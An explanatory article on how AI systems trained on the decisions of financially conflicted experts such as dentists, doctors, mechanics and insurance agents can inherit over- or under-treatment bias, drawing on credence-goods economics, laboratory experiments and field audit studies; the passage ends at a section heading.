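# Training AI on the advice of experts with financial conflicts of interest

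## Advice that clients cannot check, and machines that learn from it

Many AI systems learn from what human experts decided or advised. A program that reads dental x-rays learns from dentists' markings, and a medical or financial chatbot may learn from answers that doctors or brokers wrote. Many of these experts earn more if they recommend one option over another, as when a surgeon is paid to operate or a broker to sell. Their clients usually don't know enough to tell whether the advice was right. Economists have studied such markets since the 1970s, mostly to find out when experts cheat and which rules stop them. Training a machine on these experts' advice raises a further problem, because the machine may learn any bias their pay has introduced along with their skill.

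### A filling that nobody needed

Suppose a dentist owns her practice and earns a fee for every filling. A man in his twenties comes for a check-up with a recent x-ray, which shows a small spot of decay between two teeth. The decay has reached only the enamel, the hard outer layer of the tooth. At this stage he needs no drilling and should keep brushing well and come back in a year. The dentist recommends a filling anyway, the patient agrees and pays, and the practice's software stores the x-ray, the finding and the decision. Later, a company collects records from many such practices to train a system that recommends dental treatment.

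The dental half of this story is based on a real study. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) reports sending one man with such a lesion to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich, 50 of whom recommended at least one filling. Swiss treatment guidelines advise against a filling in his case, and so did four reference dentists who examined him independently. They thought the diagnosis took almost no effort and left hardly any room for error. Most Swiss dentists are self-employed, so a dentist who recommends a filling usually profits from it. The patient usually pays for the filling himself, and it can raise his risk of later decay.

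Training AI on expert advice is also ordinary practice. The 2025 paper *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection* reports that programs that look for tooth decay on x-rays have learned from dentists' markings.

Suppose the patient wonders a year later whether he got good advice. The tooth does not hurt and the decay has not spread, but he would see the same thing whether the filling had saved the tooth or been pointless. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, make the general point that a client can observe afterwards only whether the problem still exists, and if it is gone, he cannot tell whether he got the right treatment or too much. Another dentist could give an opinion from the old x-ray, but the patient would have to suspect something first. He has even less reason to ask if an insurer pays the bill.

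The company that trains an AI on the dentist's record is in much the same position. The record shows a lesion, a filling and, if the company adds the follow-up visit, a healthy tooth, so the dentist appears to have done well.

Economists call a service of this kind a *credence good*, meaning that the client cannot judge whether he needed it or how good it was, even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older division between search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, which he can judge after using them. Some economists also apply the term to organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set that usage aside. The dental patient has the opposite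 problem, because he knows he got a filling but not whether he needed it.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a leaking cooler in a car to illustrate several ways an expert can wrong a client who cannot check the advice.

- *Over-treatment* means a costlier or more intensive service than the client's problem needs. The mechanic replaces the whole cooler although a new gasket would have stopped the leak.
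- *Under-treatment* means a service that is too little to solve the problem. The mechanic replaces the gasket, and a few days later the cooler leaks again.
- *Overcharging* means billing for more than the expert provided. The mechanic fits a gasket and charges for a cooler.

These wrongs show up differently in data. Under-treatment is often visible because the car comes back. Over-treatment looks like success because the problem is solved. Overcharging falsifies the record. If a mechanic only changed gaskets but billed for new coolers, a model trained on the garage's bills would learn to replace coolers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that an expert who can overcharge has no reason to over-treat, since billing for expensive work without doing it saves the cost of the work. A dentist can hardly bill a patient for a filling that is not in his tooth, so she has to drill to get the fee.

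### What each way of paying rewards

How strongly an expert is tempted, and in which direction, depends on the *payment regime*, the rule that fixes what she earns.

The dentist in the example is paid for each service, an arrangement health economists call fee-for-service. Every visit, scan or filling brings in money, so the dentist has a reason to do more of them. According to *Efficiency of Ontario primary care physicians across payment models*, doctors paid this way also have reason to split their work into more, shorter visits, which can lead to a policy of one problem per visit.

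*Capitation* pays a fixed sum for each enrolled client per month or year, whether or not the client turns up. The expert gains by enrolling many people and loses a little time and material with each service she provides. The 2024 review *Looking inside the lab* summarises a laboratory experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues in which participants over-treated patients under fees and under-treated them under capitation. Capitation records are therefore not an unbiased substitute for fee records. Capitation happens to push the dentist towards the correct advice for the shallow lesion, but it would also push her towards waiting when she ought to drill a deep one.

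A *salary* pays for time, so a salaried dentist neither gains nor loses money by doing another filling. This makes salaried experts attractive as a comparison group, but their advice can be biased in other ways. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* lists needless referrals and tests among the ways salaried doctors can drive up costs. A salary also does little to protect the patient if the employer collects a fee for each filling and pressures the staff to do more of them.

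A *commission* is a payment tied to a sale, often from the firm whose product the expert recommends. Commissions are common in finance and insurance, and they influence which product the expert recommends more than how much of it. Two life insurance policies may cost the client the same but suit him very differently, and the agent has reason to prefer the one that pays her more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call this *mistreatment*, because the products differ in how well they fit the client, not only in how much they provide. They cite an audit in India in which agents commonly recommended policies that raised their commissions and did not meet the client's needs.

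A *referral fee* is a payment to an expert for sending a client to someone else. It rewards the expert for making referrals and for choosing whoever pays. HHS OIG's *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide from the US health department's inspector general, explains that it is illegal for physicians to take such payments for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The guide lists overuse, corrupted medical decisions and the steering of patients among the likely results. Steering would be easy to miss in a training set, because every referral might be medically justified and only the choice of provider distorted.

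Payers usually combine bonuses for good performance with either fees or capitation, according to *Physicians’ incentives, patients’ characteristics, and quality of care*. The bonus then works against the incentive that the fees or capitation create.

### Three ways of learning from an expert

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict an expert's decision from the case. Each training example, called a *demonstration*, pairs a case with what the expert did, such as an x-ray with a dentist's decision to place a filling. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the dentist's decision and adjusts the model to make her decision more probable next time. A language model trained on experts' written answers learns in the same way, one piece of text after another. The target is always what the expert did, and nothing in the procedure separately represents the patient's welfare.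 Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that many methods assume flawless demonstrations, although real ones often contain poor decisions. Several of the remedies they survey treat the flaws as noise. That suits a dentist who misreads x-rays sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, since such errors partly cancel over many records, but a fee pushes every record in the same direction.

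*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring an expert's goal from her decisions. The algorithm searches for a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action or outcome, under which those decisions make sense. Developers then train a model to earn as high a score as it can, which may lead it to act differently from the expert and sometimes better. The method assumes that the expert is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Anyone who uses the result to advise clients also assumes that she wants what is good for them. If the dentist fills shallow lesions because fillings pay, an accurate inference would find a goal that includes her income, and a system that pursued this goal more capably than she does would serve patients worse than one that imitated her clumsily.

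In *preference learning*, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, without having to write an answer themselves. Developers use many such judgements to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then train a second model to write answers that score well. Makers of chat assistants commonly do this after a first stage of imitation. The method assumes that the person judging can recognise the better answer and has no stake in which one wins. Either assumption can fail when the question is about the shallow lesion. A dentist may judge answers by the standards of a practice that depends on income from fillings. A patient has no fee at stake but cannot tell good advice from bad, whether in the dentist's chair or on a screen, and may well prefer the answer that sounds more thorough.

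### What counts as inherited bias

The dentist's records contain much that a machine should learn. She can tell from a grey smudge whether decay has reached the dentin, and she knows which old fillings will last. But the records also contain decisions that serve her income. Can a learner that sees only her decisions distinguish her skill from the influence of her financial interests?

Dentists can recommend the same filling for very different reasons. One has an empty afternoon and rent to pay. Another learned at dental school to fill early, believes in it, and would do the same on a salary. A third knows that fillings can wait but doubts that this patient will come back for his check-up. All three enter "filling", and a model that learns to copy their entries treats them the same.

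From here on, *inherited bias* means the part of a trained model's over- or under-treatment that would be absent if its demonstrators had no financial stake in their advice. Suppose a model recommends fillings for 30 of every 100 lesions that need none, but would recommend only 18 if the same dentists had produced its training records without a financial stake. The inherited bias is then 12 in 100. The other 18 fillings are just as unnecessary, but they come from belief, habit, caution or plain error, and changing how dentists are paid would not remove them. If the demonstrators were paid by capitation, the inherited bias would normally show up as treatment that the model fails to recommend.

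Inherited bias is harder to establish than over-treatment because its definition relies on a comparison with records that nobody has. Researchers can show that a model recommends too much treatment by comparing its advice with sound guidelines, but to show that it inherited the excess from conflicted experts, they must also argue that the excess came from those experts and not from one of several other possible sources.

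An uncertain diagnosis can lead an expert to over-treat out of caution, even when no fee rewards her for it. Most economic work on credence goods assumes that the expert knows exactly what the client needs, but Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* that this is seldom true. In the model behind their experiment, the expert pays a penalty if a cheap service fails. When her diagnosis is right only 70% of the time, most types of expert give everybody the intensive service, even though both services earn them the same margin.

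The labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to money. Dentists differ in how they mark early decay and, according to the 2025 paper on decay detection, have no agreed protocol for it. On x-rays, they usually miss early lesions rather than see too many, so a program that flags more of them than the average dentist may be more accurate, though whether to drill is a separate decision.

Unnecessary treatment can also result from how a tool is used after training. Landymore's *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* describes the journalist Joanna Stern's visit to a practice that used a tool called Pearl AI. The tool showed heavy plaque, and the dentist proposed four sessions of gum treatment costing thousands of dollars. Several other dentists looked at her teeth, disagreed, and recommended better care at home. Employees of dental offices told Stern that their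 bosses questioned them when they failed to turn the software's findings into treatment. Such pressure would produce unnecessary procedures even if the tool's training data came from dentists on a flat salary. The tool's makers may also have set it to flag findings readily, or its training labels may have overstated dental problems. This would be a case of inherited bias only if the labels overstated problems because the dentists who made them had money at stake.

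## When a paid expert over-treats: the economic model

Darby and Karni took prices as given and studied how much fraud a repair market would settle into, and how reputation and idle capacity would change that amount. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's summary of the analysis, a mechanic with idle time is tempted to do unnecessary repairs, while one with a queue of customers is tempted to bill for repairs she has not done.

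Over the next three decades, economists built formal models of such markets and reached conflicting conclusions. In Winand Emons's 1997 model, experts treat every client honestly. In Asher Wolinsky's 1993 model, some experts take on only minor repairs, so clients with bigger problems pay for two diagnoses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced many of these differences to assumptions about what the client can observe and whether he can leave after the diagnosis. They combined the cases in a single model small enough to work through by hand.

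### Two repairs and two prices

A car is leaking coolant. The owner does not know whether the gasket has worn out, which is a minor problem, or the cooler has cracked, which is a major one. Each is equally likely. A car that runs is worth 10 to him and a car that leaks is worth nothing. A new gasket costs the mechanic 2 and a new cooler costs her 6. The gasket stops the leak only if the old gasket caused it, while a new cooler stops it in either case. Events then run in this order:

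1. The mechanic posts a price for each repair.
2. The owner sees the prices and decides whether to bring the car in.
3. The mechanic examines the car and learns for certain what is wrong. The owner does not.
4. She fits a gasket or a cooler and charges the posted price for it. The owner finds out only whether the leak has stopped.

Suppose also that the owner cannot take the car elsewhere once the mechanic has opened it up, and that he can see which part she fitted, so she cannot bill him for a cooler after fitting a gasket.

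The mechanic's *markup* on a repair is its price minus its cost to her. The *fee gap* is the markup on the intensive repair minus the markup on the modest one. If she cares only about her income, and is honest when honesty doesn't reduce it, the fee gap alone determines what she does.

| Prices (gasket, cooler) | Markups | What she fits | Owner's average gain | Mechanic's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
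| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | What the car needs | 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always a cooler | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Always a gasket | 1 | 2 |

If a gasket is priced at 3 and a cooler at 8, the mechanic earns more on the cooler, so half the owners get one when a gasket would have done, which wastes 4 each time. If the prices are 4 and 7, she earns more on the gasket, so half the owners leave with a car that still leaks. The markups on the two repairs must be equal for her to have no reason to ignore her diagnosis.

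She also has a reason to choose equal markups herself. An owner who knows her costs can see from prices of 3 and 8 that he will get a cooler whatever is wrong, so he expects to gain 2 from the visit. The mechanic could leave him with the same 2 by posting 6 and 10. Those prices have equal markups, so he can trust her diagnosis, and she earns 4 instead of 2 because no money is wasted on over-treatment. If several mechanics compete, they undercut one another until almost no markup is left. Erlei and Meub (2026) had language models play this game in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, and they derive competitive prices of 3 and 7 when experts must post whole numbers.

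This result holds only if clients know what each service costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. Experts must also set their own prices. If an insurer or a ministry fixes a dentist's fees at 3 and 8, she cannot close the gap.

Economists have found over-treatment harder to explain when experts set their own prices. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2023) derives it from a market in which clients incur search costs and can gamble on a cheap minor repair from a firm that offers no diagnosis. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) derives it from price discrimination. In the 2006 version of this argument, a mechanic without rivals posts two price lists. Owners who probably have a minor problem choose the list with equal markups and get an honest diagnosis. Those who probably have a major problem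 choose the list with a bargain price for a new cooler, and some of them get one they don't need.

### An expert who cares about her client

Few experts are as selfish as this mechanic. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) models an expert who values her own income plus a fraction *a* of the client's gain. The fraction is 0 for an expert who ignores the client's gain and 1 for an expert who values it as much as her own income.

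If the prices are again 3 and 8, an expert who over-treats a client with a minor problem earns 1 more, while he pays 5 more without any added benefit. She therefore over-treats if 1 is greater than 5*a*, or *a* is below 0.2. An expert who values her client's money at a quarter of her own (*a* = 0.25) will advise him honestly.

Now let an insurer cover 80% of every bill. The intensive treatment still earns the expert 1 more, but the client's share of the extra cost is only 1, so she over-treats if *a* is below 1. The insurer pays the other 4, and she gives its losses no weight. In general, with a fee gap *g*, a price difference *d* and a share *s* that the client pays himself, the expert over-treats if

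*a* < *g* / (*s* × *d*).

Under full insurance *s* is zero, so concern for the client's costs, however strong, does not stop the dentist from over-treating. The same dentist could therefore advise self-paying patients honestly and over-treat insured ones, and a company that pooled her records would have both honest and biased advice in its training data.

Insurance reduces under-treatment, but this effect is weaker than its effect on over-treatment. At prices of 4 and 7, an expert earns 1 more by giving the modest treatment for a major problem. An uninsured client loses a solution worth 10 and saves 3, so he is worse off by 7, and the expert under-treats him only if *a* is below about 0.14. A client who is 80% insured saves only 0.6, so he is worse off by 9.4 and the threshold falls to about 0.11.

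These calculations assume that the diagnosis is certain. Balafoutas and colleagues find that when the diagnosis may be wrong and the client is fully insured, more altruistic experts are more inclined to give everybody the intensive treatment, because it protects the client and somebody else pays. Since this over-treatment comes from concern for the client rather than greed, closing the fee gap would not necessarily end it.

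Fear of a penalty can lead even an expert with equal markups to over-treat when her diagnosis is unreliable. The setup of a companion experiment, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, shows why. The client's problem is major in 40% of cases, one version of the diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and a failed treatment costs the expert 50. After a "minor" diagnosis there is still a 22% chance that the problem is major, so the modest treatment carries an expected penalty of about 11. If both treatments have a markup of 40, a selfish expert always chooses the intensive one to avoid that risk. If the intensive treatment earns her only 20, she follows the diagnosis, because the modest treatment is worth about 29 to her after the expected penalty when the diagnosis is "minor", but only about 10 when it is "major". Under these conditions, a payer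 who wants honest treatment has to reward the modest option more.

### What the client can see, and what the expert must answer for

The owner in the example could see which part the mechanic fitted. Economists call this *verifiability*, and it rules out overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the old advice to ask the mechanic for the part she took out. The advice helps only an owner who can tell an oil filter from an air filter and knows that the part came from his car. Many patients cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the dentist did a root canal and a crown or only the crown.

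*Liability* means that the expert must provide a treatment that solves the problem, which rules out under-treatment. A mechanic who is liable but whose work the owner cannot see will fit the cheapest part that stops the leak and always bill the higher price. Owners expect this, so they look only at the higher price, which competition drives down to 5 in the example. The mechanic's average cost is 4, and the owner gains 5 on average, as he did at prices of 3 and 7. Every car gets the right repair, but the owner cannot tell from the bill which repair it was.

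With both protections, over-treatment is the only fraud still possible, and the expert avoids it as long as the modest treatment earns her at least as much as the intensive one. Prices of 4 and 7, which led to under-treatment before, now lead to honest repairs. The mechanic is not allowed to leave a cracked cooler in the car, and she earns more by replacing only the gasket when that is the faulty part.

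With neither protection, the mechanic fits a gasket every time and bills for a cooler. Half the cars still leak, so a visit is worth, on average, 5 minus the higher price to the owner. If that price must also cover what the mechanic could earn elsewhere, there may be no price both accept, and the market closes.

By this account, liability is a powerful remedy but hard to apply in medicine. Some illnesses have no reliable cure, so a failed treatment doesn't prove that the doctor did too little. Courts also can't easily tell whether a patient is still in pain.

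### Capitation, commissions and referral fees

The same arithmetic applies to other payment regimes once the expert's actual income from each option replaces the posted price. Suppose that under capitation she receives 5 for each client, whatever she does. She keeps 3 if she provides the modest treatment and loses 1 if she provides the intensive one, so the fee gap is minus 4. If she withholds the intensive treatment from a client with a major problem, she saves 4 and he loses 10, so she under-treats if *a* is below 0.4.

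Liability would remove this temptation, and a fixed payment would then lead her to choose the cheapest treatment that works. Dulleck and Kerschbamer apply this point to American health maintenance organisations, which care for their members at a fixed price. Patients often complain that these organisations withhold expensive treatment. One explanation is that some of them have obtained relief from liability. Another, which they concede may be naive, is that the organisations give inexpensive treatment whenever it is enough, and patients used to conventional insurance expect more. A low treatment rate in capitation records fits both explanations, so it cannot show by itself how much of the treatment given under fees was unnecessary.

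Suppose an agent earns commissions on two insurance policies that cost the client the same. One is worth 10 to him and pays her 1, while the other is worth 6 to him and pays her 2. She recommends the worse policy if *a* is below 0.25. If the worse policy were worth 9.5 to him, she would gain 1 by recommending it and he would lose only 0.5, so even an agent who valued his money as much as her own would recommend it. Commissions therefore influence recommendations most when the products are close substitutes, which is also when an outside reviewer would find it hardest to fault any single recommendation.

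A referral fee can create a fee gap that the client does not know about. If a mechanic posts prices of 3 and 7 but a parts maker secretly pays her 1 for every cooler she fits, her true markups are 1 and 2. The owner sees prices that should keep her honest and gets a cooler he may not need. The same problem arises when a laboratory pays a doctor to order tests. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fong and colleagues (2022) in which patients unaware of such payments can get too many tests or too few. Some countries separate doctors from pharmacies to remove this kind of fee gap, because a doctor who does not sell a drug earns nothing extra by prescribing it.

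### The laboratory test

Dulleck et al. tested the model on 936 students, using the values and costs of the leaking-cooler example. Each group of eight had four sellers and four clients, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. Sellers posted whole-number prices from 1 to 11. A client or seller who did not trade received 1.6. The researchers created 16 versions of the market by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and whether clients could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. Students earned 14 euros on average.

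Without competition, the model predicted that nobody would trade if there was neither liability nor verifiability, and that either one would be enough for everyone to trade and get the right treatment. With competition, it predicted that nearly everyone would trade even if there was neither. The table covers the versions without competition or recognisable sellers. Its under-treatment rates are for clients with a major problem, and its over-treatment and overcharging rates are mostly for those with a minor one.

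| Protection | Clients who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 3% | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 3% | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability hardly helped. Dulleck et al. remark that asking for the old part is not much of a remedy.

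Sellers were also more honest than the model predicts. In the market without protection, where a selfish seller would always give the modest treatment, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. In the market with only verifiability, 16% did. Clients were perhaps too trusting, since in both markets they earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

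Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely posted prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment. Only about 4% of the price lists in that market had equal markups, and about 95% rewarded under-treatment. The most common list charged 6 for the modest treatment and 8 for the intensive one. Those prices would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest, but they give her a profit of 4 on the modest treatment and 2 on the intensive one.

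Even when markups were equal, sellers over-treated 40% of the clients who had a minor problem. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 either way. The client ends up with 6 if she gives him the modest treatment, but only 2, the same as her, if she over-treats him. Dulleck et al. suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their clients and over-treated them to even things out. So an expert who earns the same from either treatment may still have a motive that involves money. Anyone who uses equal-markup experts as an unbiased comparison group would attribute this over-treatment to belief or habit.

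Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more clients into the market, but it did not make sellers more honest overall. In the version that combined verifiability, competition and recognisable sellers, under-treatment fell from 60% to 36% while over-treatment rose from 5% to 19%.

The low over-treatment rates in the table are weak evidence about medicine because sellers chose their own prices and almost never chose ones that rewarded over-treatment. They also had perfect diagnoses and uninsured clients. The experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, with 576 participants, is closer to a doctor's situation because the researchers fixed the prices, made some diagnoses unreliable and insured some of the clients. Experts gave the efficient treatment least often when prices rewarded over-treatment and most often when prices rewarded the modest service, as theory predicts. Insurance also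 made efficient treatment less common, but the market as a whole did better because more clients were willing to trade.

### Experts who dislike lying and clients who can check

The honest sellers in these experiments may care about their clients, or they may dislike lying. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) model the second motive in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*. Each expert bears a private cost, which varies from person to person, when she tells a client with a mild problem that it is serious. This cost depends on the false statement and not on what the client pays, so insurance should not weaken it the way it weakens altruism. At prices of 3 and 8, an expert whose cost of lying exceeds 1 stays honest no matter who pays the bill. But an expert who has come to believe that her clients need the intensive treatment doesn't bear this cost, because she isn't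 knowingly lying.

In the laboratory test of this model, about 60% of experts exaggerated when they saw a mild case, and 5.45% never lied, even when honesty cost them money. Around 80% of clients accepted the high-priced offers. The model also allows for honest mistakes. If a third of problems are serious and experts misread one in five mild problems as serious, only 71% of the cases they sincerely call serious really are, so even truthful experts' records would include unnecessary treatment.

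Clients can also protect themselves by seeking a second opinion or running a test, but this may not make experts fully honest. An extended model in *Doing Less for More* (2025) lets a client reject one expert's recommendation and visit another, and it has no equilibrium in which opportunistic experts always tell the truth. In Kim's *Trust, but Verify* (2025), the client can buy information about his problem after hearing a single expert's recommendation. If the expert were always honest, the client would have no reason to pay for a check, and without checks the expert would have a reason to cheat. Some cheating therefore remains even though clients can catch it.

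Kim also finds that clients do best when checking is moderately expensive. If checking costs too much, clients never do it, and the expert cannot easily earn their trust. If it is free, they cannot credibly refuse to check, and the expert can charge them everything the treatment is worth. At a moderate cost, the expert has to lower the price of the intensive treatment to make checking worthwhile, and clients keep the savings. Kim concludes that cheap AI diagnostic tools should help clients as long as checking does not become free. But Kim assumes that the result of the check depends on the client's true problem. A tool trained on the records of experts who over-treat would tend to confirm their recommendations, including the unnecessary ones.

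## How large the distortion is: field studies of over-treatment

Unlike the sellers in Dulleck et al.'s laboratory markets, doctors often cannot set their own prices, and some of the prices set for them reward providing more treatment. To find out how experts respond, economists have sent actors to consult them and have studied what happened when governments changed fees.

Field studies of over-treatment measure two things. The *level* of over-treatment is the share of clients whom experts advise to have something they don't need. The *effect of pay* is how much the advice changes when the expert's financial stake changes but the case stays the same. A dentist who fills shallow lesions out of habit raises the level but not the effect of pay. Only the effect of pay shows how much over-treatment would disappear if the financial stake were removed, and it is harder to measure.

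### How often experts over-treat

A good way to measure the level of over-treatment is to send *standardised patients*, actors who present the same scripted case to many experts. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one, the man with the shallow lesion, to 180 Zurich dentists, and 28% recommended fillings, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. These dentists proposed between one and six fillings each and together picked out 13 different teeth, although the four reference dentists had seen only three small lesions and a harmless shadow. Fees alone don't easily explain so much disagreement, and some of these dentists may have misread the x-ray.

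Waiting times also suggest that money mattered. The man waited about nine working days for an appointment on average, and each extra day was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary filling. Gottschalk and colleagues reason that a dentist with an empty chair gains from any filling that covers its costs, much like Darby and Karni's idle mechanic. But they could not assign waiting times at random. A dentist may have gaps in her diary because she is a poor dentist, which would produce the same pattern without any influence of pay.

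For *Quantifying the Financial Impact of Overuse in Primary Care in China*, Si, Bateman and colleagues (2023) sent 18 actors on 492 visits to 63 primary care hospitals in a city in western China. The actors described symptoms of asthma or of unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain. Medical experts compared the doctors' tests and drugs with national guidelines and found something unnecessary in 72% of visits. Those visits cost more than twice as much as the others. The 72% is not comparable with the 28% for Zurich dentists, because one unnecessary test was enough for a visit to count, while the Zurich study counted a visit only if the dentist recommended drilling.

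Si and colleagues think the way China finances primary care probably caused the over-treatment. The hospitals charged little or nothing for consultations and earned their money from tests and drugs, and doctors received bonuses that typically rose with the revenue they generated. More competent doctors over-treated about as often as less competent ones, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. But public and private hospitals paid their doctors similarly, so the sample had no group without the incentive, and habit or caution could have produced the same 72%.

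Over-treatment is also common where doctors earn no fee. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an Indian audit by Das and colleagues in which 70% of providers gave unnecessary treatment. The rate was high in both private clinics and public ones, where doctors usually draw a salary.

### Taking away the profit on a prescription

To isolate the effect of pay, researchers have to change the doctor's financial stake without changing the patient. This was unusually easy in Chinese hospitals around 2010. The hospitals ran their own pharmacies, could add 15% to a drug's wholesale price, and often paid doctors bonuses that depended on revenue. Drug companies sometimes also paid doctors kickbacks of up to 20% of a prescription's value. A patient could remove most of this incentive by saying he would buy his medicine somewhere else.

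Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, trained 15 students to pose as patients in 60 Beijing hospitals. The students complained of two days of tiredness, a sore throat and slight dizziness, with a temperature of 37°C. Chinese guidelines reserve antibiotics for confirmed bacterial infections, so any antibiotic prescribed on these symptoms was unnecessary. In some visits, after the examination, the student mentioned a sister-in-law who worked at a drug store and could offer a discount. Each version of the script was used in 60 of the 300 visits.

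| What the student did | Visits that ended with an antibiotic |
|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63.3% |
| Offered the doctor a cheap pen at the start | 50.0% |
| Mentioned having read that simple colds don't need antibiotics | 43.3% |
| Planned to buy the drugs elsewhere | 11.7% |
| Mentioned the reading and planned to buy elsewhere | 8.3% |

When doctors could no longer profit from the sale, they prescribed 80% fewer unnecessary antibiotics and none of the more powerful ones, which should be kept for serious infections.

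The other versions of the script tested rival explanations. If doctors sincerely believed that antibiotics would help, it should not have mattered where the patient bought them. If they prescribed antibiotics to please patients, a gift should have made them prescribe more, but it seems to have made them prescribe less, though this fall is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the students. Doctors may also have assumed that a patient with a relative in a drug store knew more about medicines. This can explain only part of the fall in prescriptions for those patients, because students who openly showed such knowledge still received antibiotics in 43% of visits.

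The doctors also took less trouble over patients who planned to buy their drugs elsewhere. In the basic version, about a third of the doctors who prescribed something explained how to take it, but none did when the patient planned to buy elsewhere. Some of the fall in antibiotic prescriptions may therefore reflect indifference. That is still an effect of pay, but it means a doctor with no stake in the sale does not necessarily give her best advice.

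A later review, *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, reports a similar fall in these researchers' work in Beijing, from 85% to 14%.

### When an insurer pays the bill

In *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, Lu (2014) varied both the doctor's profit and the patient's insurance. In the summer of 2010, she and an assistant visited doctors in leading Beijing hospitals, posing as relatives of an elderly man who lived in another region. Consulting a doctor on behalf of an absent relative is common in China. They told some doctors that they would buy the medicine at the hospital and others that the man would buy it near his home. They independently varied whether they registered him as insured or uninsured.

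In one of the study's two cases, the patient was a man with high blood sugar, high blood pressure and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. He needed drugs for the first two, but medical guidelines advised against a drug for the third, so a doctor who prescribed one was over-treating him. The table gives the average monthly cost, across both cases, of the drugs for blood sugar and blood pressure.

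| Patient | Doctor's hospital sells the drugs | Patient buys elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 64% prescribed the unneeded drug; 425 yuan a month | 28%; 325 yuan |
| Uninsured | 40%; 299 yuan | 40%; 307 yuan |

For insured patients, the chance of profit raised the rate of unneeded prescriptions by 36 percentage points and the monthly cost by about 31%. For uninsured patients, it made no clear difference to either. But 40% of uninsured patients received the unneeded drug even when the doctor had nothing to gain, so pay cannot explain that over-treatment. The experiment's most quoted result is that prescriptions cost 43% more for insured patients. That figure compares insured with uninsured patients when the doctor stood to profit from both, so it measures the effect of insurance, not pay.

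The formula from the economic model, *a* < *g* / (*s* × *d*), predicts something close to this. A 15% markup on the wholesale price is about 13% of what the patient pays. A doctor who kept all of it would prescribe a useless drug to an uninsured patient only if she valued his money at less than 0.13 times her own. Lu assumes that an insured patient pays 15% of the bill, which raises the threshold to about 0.87, so all but the most considerate doctors would over-treat him.

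Lu favours a different explanation, that a doctor who writes an expensive prescription for an uninsured patient risks losing the whole sale because the patient may decide not to buy. Consistent with this, doctors who stood to profit prescribed a smaller share of brand-name drugs to uninsured patients than doctors who did not. Doctors with nothing to gain also prescribed insured and uninsured patients drugs that cost about the same. If they had been trying to save patients money, one would expect them to have prescribed cheaper drugs to the uninsured.

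Each percentage in the table is based on only 25 visits. Currie, Lin and Meng criticised an earlier version because one of its two testers was the researcher herself and because the testers sometimes saw the same doctor within a week. They note that the results are no longer statistically significant without those visits. Their own experiment used more actors and more visits. Its patients were uninsured, and it found a very large effect of pay, whereas Lu found none among uninsured patients. The two experiments differed in the illness, the drug and the price, and any of these might explain the disagreement. An antibiotic for a cold costs far less than lifelong treatment for diabetes, so a doctor prescribing the antibiotic had less reason to fear losing the patient over the bill.

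### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Many doctors outside China also profit from the drugs they prescribe. Toshiaki Iizuka (2007) studied Japan, where doctors could both prescribe and sell drugs. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary, a drug's markup influenced whether doctors prescribed it, but doctors were willing to give up some profit to save their patients money. This behavior fits an expert who cares about her client's money, but less than she cares about her own.

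Some Swiss regions let doctors sell drugs, while others require them to send patients to a pharmacy. Boris Kaiser and Christian Schmid (2016) compared the two groups of doctors in *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?* and estimated that permission to sell raised drug costs by around 30% per patient. They adjusted for differences between the doctors and the regions, but the rules were not assigned at random. The figure covers all drug spending, needed and unneeded, so it doesn't directly measure how many prescriptions were wrong.

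Removing one source of profit can push doctors towards another. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) examines a rule that required Chinese doctors to reduce drugs as a share of total medical spending. Doctors prescribed fewer drugs but increased other spending, so the total did not change. They did this only with insured patients. A researcher who looked at prescriptions alone would have concluded that the rule had worked.

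### Paying more for everything

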